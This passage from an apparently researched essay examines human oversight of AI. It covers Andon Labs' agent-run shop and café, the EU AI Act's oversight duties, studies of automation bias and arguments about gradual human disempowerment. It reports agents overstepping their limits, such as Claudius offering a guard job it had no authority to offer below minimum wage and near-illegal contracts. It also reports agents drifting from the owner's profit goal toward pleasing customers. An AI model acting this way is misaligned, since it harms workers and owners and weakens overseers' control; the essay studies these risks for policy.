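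People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. They also approved every purchase, because Anthropic had deliberately kept the agents away from the payment page, and they got the agents out of trouble. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree a fixed price for onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, offered somebody a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic concluded that the agents needed "a great deal of human support", but it did not publish how many hours people worked, so outsiders can't tell whether the shop would still have made a profit if it had paid for that work.

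### A café in Stockholm and the shop's accounts

On 18 April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona, which is built on Google's Gemini. Mona found the coffee supplier, set the menu prices, hired the baristas and applied for the food permits, according to Business Today (2026). People make the coffee. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove during the first week of stocking up. When the baristas objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The staff put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

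In these exchanges the baristas correct Mona, their manager, during paid working hours, so any estimate of what Mona costs should include that time. The café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, according to Fortune. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had sold a little over $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

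Andon Market has done no better. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot visited in September and found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon. Screens on the wall showed that the original $100,000 was down to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on 2 December, shows "$26,247.21" on the shop's tablet, with no explanation in the caption. If this is the remaining budget, the shop lost nearly as much in under three months as in its first five, but it might be something else, such as total sales.

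The real losses are probably larger than the screens show. Two full-time clerks at $20 an hour would cost about $35,000 over five months, which is most of the $40,000 that was gone by September. Rent, stock and computing would add to that, so the lab is presumably paying some of the bills with other money.

None of this shows that Luna costs more than a human manager would. Many new shops lose money, and the takings of one this quiet might not cover a manager's salary either. A fair test would need a similar shop run by a human. The lab blames the expense of rent and staff, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by the lab. The lab also says that its vending machines could make a profit by the end of 2025, and it expects the shop and café to follow as models improve. Vending machines have no clerks and low rent, so their success is only modest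 evidence about shops.

The losses also don't count against the prediction that firms adopt such systems when they become cheaper. Andon Labs wants to learn how agents fail and, Barmann suspects, to get publicity, and it can do both with a shop that loses money every month.

### When the machine gives the orders

Luna sets shifts, tells clerks what to check, watches them through cameras and can recommend firing them. By the definitions used so far, a machine is tasking and monitoring people and doing much of their oversight. In the specialist-work account, people give machines their goals. Andon Market seems to reverse this, and the instructions for Project Vend went further by listing human labour as something the agent could buy by the hour.

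A human shop manager also directs the clerks and takes instructions from the owner. Directing staff is part of a manager's skilled work, so a machine that replaces the manager takes over that task along with ordering stock and setting prices. Andon Labs still owns the shop, chose profit as its aim and pays for everything. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna described the shop as fully owned by the lab and its success as measured by profitability and brand growth.

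I think this reply works, but it changes the account to one in which people set the tasks at the top of an organisation and need not set them anywhere below. A clerk whose hours, instructions and warnings all come from Luna gets little help from the fact that somebody once typed an instruction to make a profit. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes workers who called having an AI boss "nauseating and disgusting", though Carson seems fairly content.

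The reply that "the owner set the goal" could also be uninformative, much like the Defense Science Board's claim that people supervise every autonomous system "at some level". Somebody gave every machine its first instruction, so the reply is informative only if it rules out some cases.

The reply would be empty if the goal made no difference to what the agent did, and there are signs of this. The lab asked for a profit, but in Luna's post the real experiment is whether an AI can "build something that matters to a neighborhood". The vending agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of making money. In both cases the agent seems to have followed habits from its training more than the owner's instruction. Andon Labs found that reminding its agents about profit brought them back on course, so the goal still had some effect, but somebody had to keep repeating it. If the lab changed Luna's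 aim from profit to, say, the highest wages the shop could afford, and the shop carried on as before, the reply would fail.

Oversight also means little unless the owner is willing to reject what the agent proposes, and here people did. They stopped the email to MIT, the onion contract and the $10 guard, and they told Luna to reconsider its handling of an employee who had been late. According to Ynetnews, the lab says it intervenes only when a decision is illegal or unethical. But it intervened in the dismissal because Luna was doing nothing, so the lab's staff were following the business more closely than that policy implies. An owner with a thousand such shops could not follow each one that closely.

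Finally, the owner's power would mean little if nobody could run the shop without the agent. John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, met this problem on a small scale in June, when they tried to buy two mugs at Andon Market. Customers there pay by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, the agent, which was offline. A clerk was in the shop, but nobody had authorised him to take money, and the sale took about two weeks of emails to complete.

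## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

In most of the cases so far, the company that ran the machine decided how closely people would watch it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act limits that choice for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of all these systems, unlike the German and Chinese rules, which cover only driverless cars.

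### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides oversight duties between a system's provider, which develops it, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must be proportionate to those risks and to the system's autonomy. The provider can build the safeguards into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

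The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

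Article 14 generally requires that people be able to step in, but not that they approve each result. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Statewatch's *Annex I* shows that this category excludes systems that only check whether a person is who they claim to be. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum work on the ground that it is disproportionate, although a false match in these areas could deprive someone of their liberty.

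None of these duties applies yet. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. Until the duties apply, evidence about whether such oversight works has to come from elsewhere, mostly from experiments.

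### An example from hiring

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework for human oversight and gives the example of software that assesses job interviews. Applicants record their answers on video. One part of the software transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100.

The European Commission's *Employment* page lists as high-risk both software that scores applicants' answers and a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters who are free to override it. The ranking tool is included because its output is still a primary input to the recruiters' decision. Software that only schedules interviews is exempt. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change a system's classification, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Mona, the agent that hired the baristas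 for Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, would probably count as high-risk too.

Suppose a company receives 400 recorded interviews and invites the 20 highest-scoring applicants to meet the team. One applicant scores 31 because the software garbled her accented speech.

| What the law requires | What the recruiter would need |
|---|---|
| Understanding the system's limits | To know whom it learned from and which accents it transcribes badly |
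| Awareness of automation bias | Training, and time to form a view before seeing the score |
| Interpreting the output | To know what a score of 31 means and which answers lowered it |
| Disregarding or reversing it | Permission to correct the transcript and invite her anyway |
| Stopping the system | A way to halt the scoring and assess people by hand |

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into practical questions, such as whether recruiters can correct errors and adjust rankings in ordinary cases as well as in predefined exceptional ones.

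These powers only help the applicant if a recruiter watches her interview. At ten minutes each, watching the 380 rejected interviews would take 63 hours and cancel much of the saving. Watching 19 chosen at random would take about three hours. If the software had wrongly rejected 19 people, the recruiter would find one of them on average. That interview might reveal the problem with accents, and the company could then rescore everybody. If the recruiter treated it as an isolated mistake, the other 18 would stay rejected.

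### Oversight that people are owed

The applicant may want an explanation as well as an accurate score. The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person whom such a decision significantly harms require the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision unless they know the reasons for it. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets an AI agent to work must answer for what it does, even when they are not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

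This is a serious objection to the specialist-work account, which explains human work mainly by its cost. If the applicant is owed an accountable decision-maker, that remains true even when the software is cheaper and more accurate than any recruiter.

A defender of the account could reply that a legal duty is a cost like any other. The company adds the recruiter's time and the risk of a fine to the machine's side of the inequality, and automates if the total is still lower. This is plausible as a prediction of what companies will do. It suggests that they will automate less where the required oversight is expensive, and that many will do the minimum the law allows.

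But a duty is supposed to stop a company from deciding that a cost isn't worth paying. Under the Act, breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Suppose proper oversight would cost a company €200,000 a year, and neglecting it would bring a 1% chance of a €15 million fine. The expected fine is €150,000, so a company that followed the inequality would break the law. The inequality also leaves out what the applicant gains from having someone answer to her, unless she can make the company pay for denying it. The reply therefore can't explain why a parliament would require oversight that saves nobody money, though it does explain how much oversight a company will buy.

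The objection has a weakness, because Article 14's stated purpose is to reduce risk and the duty to explain falls on the deployer, which is usually an organisation. So a company could explain and answer for rejecting a job applicant even if no recruiter had reviewed the decision. Accountability is a good reason to make someone answer for the system, but the case for having a person watch its output depends much more on whether that person catches errors.

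### Do overseers catch errors?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias. People overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when the advice is wrong. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions.

The experiment closest to Article 14 came from the Commission's research centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two real applicants for a job or a loan. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that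 used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and they favoured men with the discriminatory one. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. A model's bias can apparently influence overseers even when they ignore most of its advice.

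The payments may have contributed, because the researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned more by always following either model. But many employers also reward recruiters for finding good performers, and in interviews the participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

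A 2025 experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much stronger deference. In it, 528 people screened job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026), which cites the result, reports that people chose equally across racial groups without AI, but picked the group that a biased AI favoured up to 90% of the time. The 90% figure is a maximum and may not be typical.

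Expertise helps people catch an AI system's errors, but not reliably enough. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

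*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that looks more reassuring. Pathologists' diagnoses were more accurate overall with AI help than without it. Accuracy got worse in only 32 of the 5,264 readings with AI (0.6%), and only 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. But the AI was wrong in just 120 readings, so those 12 are a tenth of the cases in which it could have misled a pathologist. The low total mostly reflects the model's accuracy and is weaker evidence of how well pathologists would cope with a less accurate model.

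### When the system is better than its overseer

Oversight is harder to justify when the overseer is worse at the task than the system. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh the cost of each test before the system answers. The system was right on 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without them.

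The physicians were generalists, whereas a hospital would normally give such cases to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the cases were simulations and did not show what would happen to patients. The gap was smaller on more ordinary emergency cases (80% against 47%). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in a separate study of actual emergency patients.

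Microsoft's study compared the system with physicians and did not test oversight, but its figures can show what an overseer would have to achieve. Suppose a physician reviews every AI diagnosis and replaces the ones she doubts with her own. Let *w* be the share of wrong diagnoses she replaces and *r* the share of right ones. If her own diagnoses are right 36% of the time, her review breaks even when

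0.17 × *w* × 0.36 = 0.83 × *r*.

She must therefore be about 14 times as likely to replace a wrong diagnosis as a right one. If she replaces half of the wrong ones and only 5% of the right ones, which would take good judgement, accuracy still falls from 83% to 82%. Her real task is probably harder, because the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be harder than average for her too.

If she sends the doubtful cases to a specialist who is right 80% of the time, instead of replacing the diagnosis herself, accuracy rises to 89% with the same pattern of doubts. An overseer who is worse than the machine at the whole task can still be useful if she has some ability to tell when it is wrong and somewhere better to send the case. She might also notice information the AI was never given, such as a symptom missing from the patient's file.

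*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on combining people and AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining the two tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creating content, which is a concern for Article 14 because the output of most high-risk systems feeds into a decision.

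Later medical trials have found slightly better results for physicians working with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2024 trial in which giving physicians GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, physicians improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but they still did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Meta-analyses published in 2026 also found that clinicians with AI do better on average than clinicians without it, though the results vary widely. These findings are encouraging for a hospital choosing whether to give its doctors AI, but much less useful to a regulator deciding whether to require a doctor to check the AI.

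### Who takes the blame

Requiring human oversight could do harm if overseers often miss errors. The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require it in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), and argued that people mostly cannot do the job the policies give them. The promise of oversight then makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm, and when the algorithm does harm, the government can blame the official who failed to correct it.

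EU law guards against part of this. Adding a recruiter does not remove a hiring tool from the Act's high-risk category, so the company still has to meet the Act's other requirements. Organisations face more temptation under an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and an organisation could try to avoid that rule by having someone click "approve". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

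In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the problem of blaming the nearest person for a system's failure when that person had little control. Blaming that person protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled crew stalled the aircraft. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how automation had left them little practice at flying by hand.

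A Waymo agent who gives a wrong answer about a school bus could end up in this position, and so could a recruiter with 400 interviews to check. The AI Act puts its duties on providers and deployers, so a regulator would fine the company, not the recruiter. The company must also give her authority and support, but the Act doesn't stop it from dismissing her. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that the Act also leaves open how people and organisations should share responsibility for a decision a person and an AI made together.

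It would also be difficult to prove that automation bias affected her. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that a court would need to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided. In hiring there may be no agreed answer, because the provider might define fairness by a statistical measure, while EU discrimination law depends more on context and judges' intuition.

### What might make oversight work

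Article 14 addresses automation bias mainly by requiring awareness of it, which is probably not very effective. In a study by Gaudeul and colleagues, warning professionals about discrimination did not make them less likely to follow the discriminatory model, though a warning about automation bias might work differently.

Explanations of a model's output have also had disappointing results. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 US clinicians. Advice from a systematically biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and by 9.1 points when the model also showed which parts of an X-ray had influenced it. The difference between the two reductions was too small to distinguish from chance.

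Changing how people work looks more promising. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A recruiter should therefore be able to fix a score as easily as accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting advice, for example by having them decide first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less, and employers who want fast hiring may also dislike them.

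The two-person rule for biometric matches should help if the two people make different mistakes. If both start from the same suggested match, they may make the same mistake, much as two copies of a language model do. Requiring them to confirm the match separately is a sensible precaution, but both can still see the computer's suggestion.

Other proposals rely less on the individual. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend clear guidance on when to override, reviews of the overrides and regular checks of the outcomes for bias. These measures would probably have revealed the problem with accents sooner than a recruiter watching one interview at a time. But the evidence for them is thin. Gaudeul and colleagues based their recommendations partly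 on interviews and workshops with 13 participants, 14 experts and 8 policymakers, and did not test them in an experiment.

A company could also test its overseers by planting errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. It might give a few invented applicants scores that are obviously too low and count how many the recruiters correct. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. The technical standards could require companies to measure that share. A company whose recruiters corrected only one planted error in seven would then find it hard to call their approval a safeguard.

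## The argument that human direction will become nominal

A recruiter who approves every score from a hiring program has formal control, meaning the right to decide whom the company interviews, but the program's scores determine who is interviewed. To have effective control, she must also know enough to disagree and be able to bear the consequences of disagreeing. The most general objection to the specialist-work account is that people could keep formal control of nearly everything but lose effective control, because the organisations that assign the work and use the results are also becoming automated.

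### Very capable AI as a set of services

Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at most kinds of thinking, have usually pictured a single agent that improves itself and acts on the world. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead proposed what it called comprehensive AI services, in which many separate systems would each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. AI would also automate the research that produces such systems, so the collection could grow until it covered nearly every task, including building new services. Autonomous agents would be among the products, but people would not need them to get the benefits of very capable AI.

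Drexler takes cancer research as an example. Other writers had warned that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. He replies that medical research consists of many tasks. Different systems could model cells, design experiments and compare proposals, while funders, regulators, doctors and patients decided what to pay for and what to try.

Drexler bases his case for lasting human control on a distinction between tactics and strategy. He accepts that competition will push people to let machines guide missiles and trade shares, because slow decisions lose in those areas. Strategy allows more time, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, so a leader who chooses among them gives up little. He adds that leaders will want to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

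The argument about options is the weakest part. Drexler says that a leader short of time could scan the menu and make "a quick, gut choice". A leader who picks in a minute from options she did not produce and cannot evaluate has formal control, but the outcome depends mostly on which options she is given. Drexler also warns that competition may favour systems whose proposals are appealing rather than good. A leader's wish to keep her authority may not be enough to preserve it, because shareholders could replace a chief executive who kept losing money by overruling good advice.

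### Why tools might lose to agents

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it, and a person decides whether to drive it. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen later argued that people will not be content with such tools, for an economic reason and a technical one.

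The economic reason is that the person becomes the slowest step. By Amdahl's law, if a person's part takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. Suppose a purchase takes ten hours, one of which is a manager's approval. Removing the approval would save only 10% of the time. If machines cut the other nine hours to six minutes, the approval takes up 91% of the time, and removing it would make the purchase eleven times faster.

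People may also start to do more harm than good. Branwen describes a form of chess in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The technical reason is that acting helps a system learn. A system that can choose its next experiment, collect its own data or decide when to think longer will often learn more from the same effort. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent need never do worse than a tool, because it can always decline to act and give advice instead. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it leaves out the cost of a wrong action, which can outweigh every other term in the cost inequality.

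AI companies have since built agents in large numbers. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, says this is because users want agents and agents make business sense. Claude Code's users moved from approving each step to interrupting only when something looked wrong, as Branwen would expect.

This argument doesn't refute Drexler's picture, because his services can include agents with bounded tasks. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, an online comment, quotes a later statement in which he assumes that worries about agents are important. The comment accepts that tools tend to become agents but treats this as only a weak objection to research on tools, because anyone who can build safe general AI could probably build dangerous agents by the same methods, whether or not the components included tools. Drexler had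 conceded much the same in 2019, when he wrote that a world with comprehensive services could use them to build agents.

Drexler and Branwen therefore agree about fast decisions but disagree about slow, high-stakes ones. Amdahl's law matters little for the slow decisions, since a board that spends a week on a yearly plan adds about 2% to the year. But fast decisions can limit the options left for slow ones. If purchasing and hiring systems have signed a thousand contracts since the last meeting, the board may be able to afford only one plan.

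### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from companies to whole societies. Its argument does not depend on a sudden jump in AI ability or on AI rebelling.

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and cooperation.
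3. When AI can do the work better or more cheaply, the institutions need people less, and people lose influence over them.
4. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue that reward more effectively.
5. Power in one institution brings power in the others, so losses in one area cause losses elsewhere.
6. People end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

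About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. If AI does the work, the income goes elsewhere, and companies produce for whoever receives it. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages first rise and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages don't show that people's position is safe.

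States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its people educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI to an oil-funded state, which can give its citizens less attention.

The argument about culture is less familiar. A belief that ruined the communities holding it used to die out with them, which limited how harmful a successful belief could be. If AI systems write, spread and respond to much of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human communities.

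Trying to fix one of these problems can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, that replaces the lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim to have a solution, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

The move from the third step to the sixth is open to doubt. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote, which suggests that voting can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But workers may also support generous pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and no country has tried democracy with an economy that requires almost no human labour.

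*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part of the argument as a flowchart. AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose the jobs that paid enough to live on, and they can no longer afford basic needs. The paper classifies this process as unintended and caused by many systems together, so much of its remedy concerns how society adapts to AI and supports people. The flowchart shows the order of events but doesn't provide evidence that each step leads to the next.

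The third step of this argument contradicts the specialist-work account, which treats choosing the work and using the results as costs an organisation bears either way, so that they cancel out of the inequality. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to compete for decision-making as well as labour. Managers and investors, whom the account exempts, are specialists too, and if a machine could set a company's goals at lower total cost, the inequality would favour replacing them. To answer this objection, a defender of the account needs some reason other than cost for replacement to stop, such as ownership, law or politics.

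### A firm automated one job at a time

Suppose a woman owns a firm that makes garden chairs. She replaces her buyer, production planner, inspector and general manager with AI, in that order.

| Job she automates | What she still decides | What she now depends on AI for |
|---|---|---|
| Buying timber and screws | The budget, the quality and which suppliers to avoid | Good prices and prompt delivery |
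| Planning production | Which chairs to sell and roughly how many | The daily schedule |
| Checking the chairs and the accounts | Which faults she will tolerate | Knowing whether the other systems work |
| Managing products, prices and staff | The aim of the business and what to do with the profit | The options she chooses from |

After the first two replacements, the firm exactly fits the specialist-work account. The third changes her position more than it seems to. The old inspector could tell her that the buyer was accepting damp timber. Now she hears about damp timber only if the checking system reports it, and that system may miss the same problems as the buying system. She still has all her earlier legal powers. She could also restore some independent checking cheaply, for instance by paying a carpenter to saw up ten chairs a month.

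After the fourth replacement, the firm resembles the shop that Luna manages, and the owner mostly chooses among plans. How much that choice is worth depends on what it costs her to refuse the AI's plan. Suppose that plan would earn $500,000 a year and the one she prefers, which keeps an old workshop open, would earn $350,000. She can follow her own judgement and still live well. Then her rivals automate too, and competition lowers the price of chairs until the AI's plan earns $40,000 a year. Her plan still earns $150,000 less, so it now loses $110,000 a year, and she can no longer afford to choose it even though she still has the authority to do so.

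Competition already limits owners in this way, since a firm that paid double the usual wage would not last long. Today competition also makes a chair firm please the people who sit on chairs, but that could change. Suppose the firm instead made cooling fans for data centres, software bought the fans, and the data centres' owners let software spend their income on more data centres. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, call this kind of arrangement a "production web". In it, automated companies trade mainly with one another because that is faster, and eventually none needs to serve human well-being to stay in business.

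The owner would still receive the profits, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would not necessarily keep the owner in charge. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. His example is England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. That shift took generations, however, and the power passed to other humans.

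### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves too little room for people to fight back. He objects that nearly every feedback loop in its scenario makes the problem worse, whereas disruptive technology has usually provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. He imagines politics dividing between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

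Jedlička also doubts the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly, China's government controls its companies tightly, and the United States regulates AI lightly. Some countries might therefore keep people in charge of things that others hand over to AI.

He is right that a society does not simply watch its own decline. But he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so people can resist and still lose control. His more recent example is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which was partly for rules on AI. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and according to the third step of the argument, AI would remove that leverage. People would therefore be in a much better position to win lasting rules before AI can replace them than afterwards.

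Kulveit and colleagues discuss countermeasures, including compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI may own. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because a company gains more by evading a rule the more value the rule makes it forgo. Jedlička's criticism therefore applies more to their forecast than to their advice.

### The case for more human supervision

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the opposite forecast. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. Factory work changed similarly when machines took over manual tasks and people began to program, monitor and repair them. In slides on the World Bank's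 website, Narayanan goes further, predicting that most tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring human approval of every action either turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor, which is close to Branwen's view. They prefer methods that need less constant attention, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and giving a system access only to what its task requires. They expect market forces to drive most of this, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to do the rest.

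Much of their case depends on separating capability (what a system can do) from power (how far it can change the world around it). A more capable system need not get more power. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, if a bank requires two people to sign every large payment, a more skilled accountant still needs a second person's signature.

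Kulveit and colleagues could accept all of that and still worry that the bank will drop the two-signature rule because a rival has done so and makes payments faster. A limit outside the machine lasts only as long as the institution maintains it. Anthropic relaxed such a limit when it let some code changes through without human approval. It had sensible reasons and the results have been good so far, but the gradual process would also look like this at the start.

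The two papers make opposite predictions about competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads, Cruise lost its licence and was due to close, and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They believe safety contributed to Waymo's success. Their examples, which also include Tesla, cover only four companies, and the outcome depended partly on a regulator's power to withdraw a licence. Waymo's lead is also weak evidence about human direction, because a company can be safe and still need few people to oversee its machines.

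Their essay also leaves out military AI, which they say needs separate analysis. This is a reasonable limit for one essay but a large gap in the reply, because Drexler, Branwen, and Kulveit and colleagues all see strong pressure on armed forces to hand over decisions.

### Is running a company like chess?

Narayanan and Kapoor grant that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the computer. They think few real tasks are like chess, and predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, objected that there is no reason to expect evolution to have brought human forecasting close to the limit of what is possible. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability was never only biological, and that the fair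 comparison is between AI and people who use AI.

That reply holds only where the person improves the result. In the pooled experiments on people working with AI, adding a person tended to worsen the results when the AI alone did better than the person alone. If choosing a firm's strategy turns out to be like chess, an owner who overrules the AI will usually lose money. But a business, unlike chess, has no fixed aim, so the owner who wants to keep her old workshop isn't making an error that a better strategist would correct.

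*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan himself seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. If that interpretation is correct, people would still run companies in the future he expects, but Kulveit and colleagues would call their control nominal.

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But it argues that this is the wrong question, because AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to forecast beyond the world they describe, while *Gradual Disempowerment* is about where the process ends, so both accounts could be right, but about different decades.

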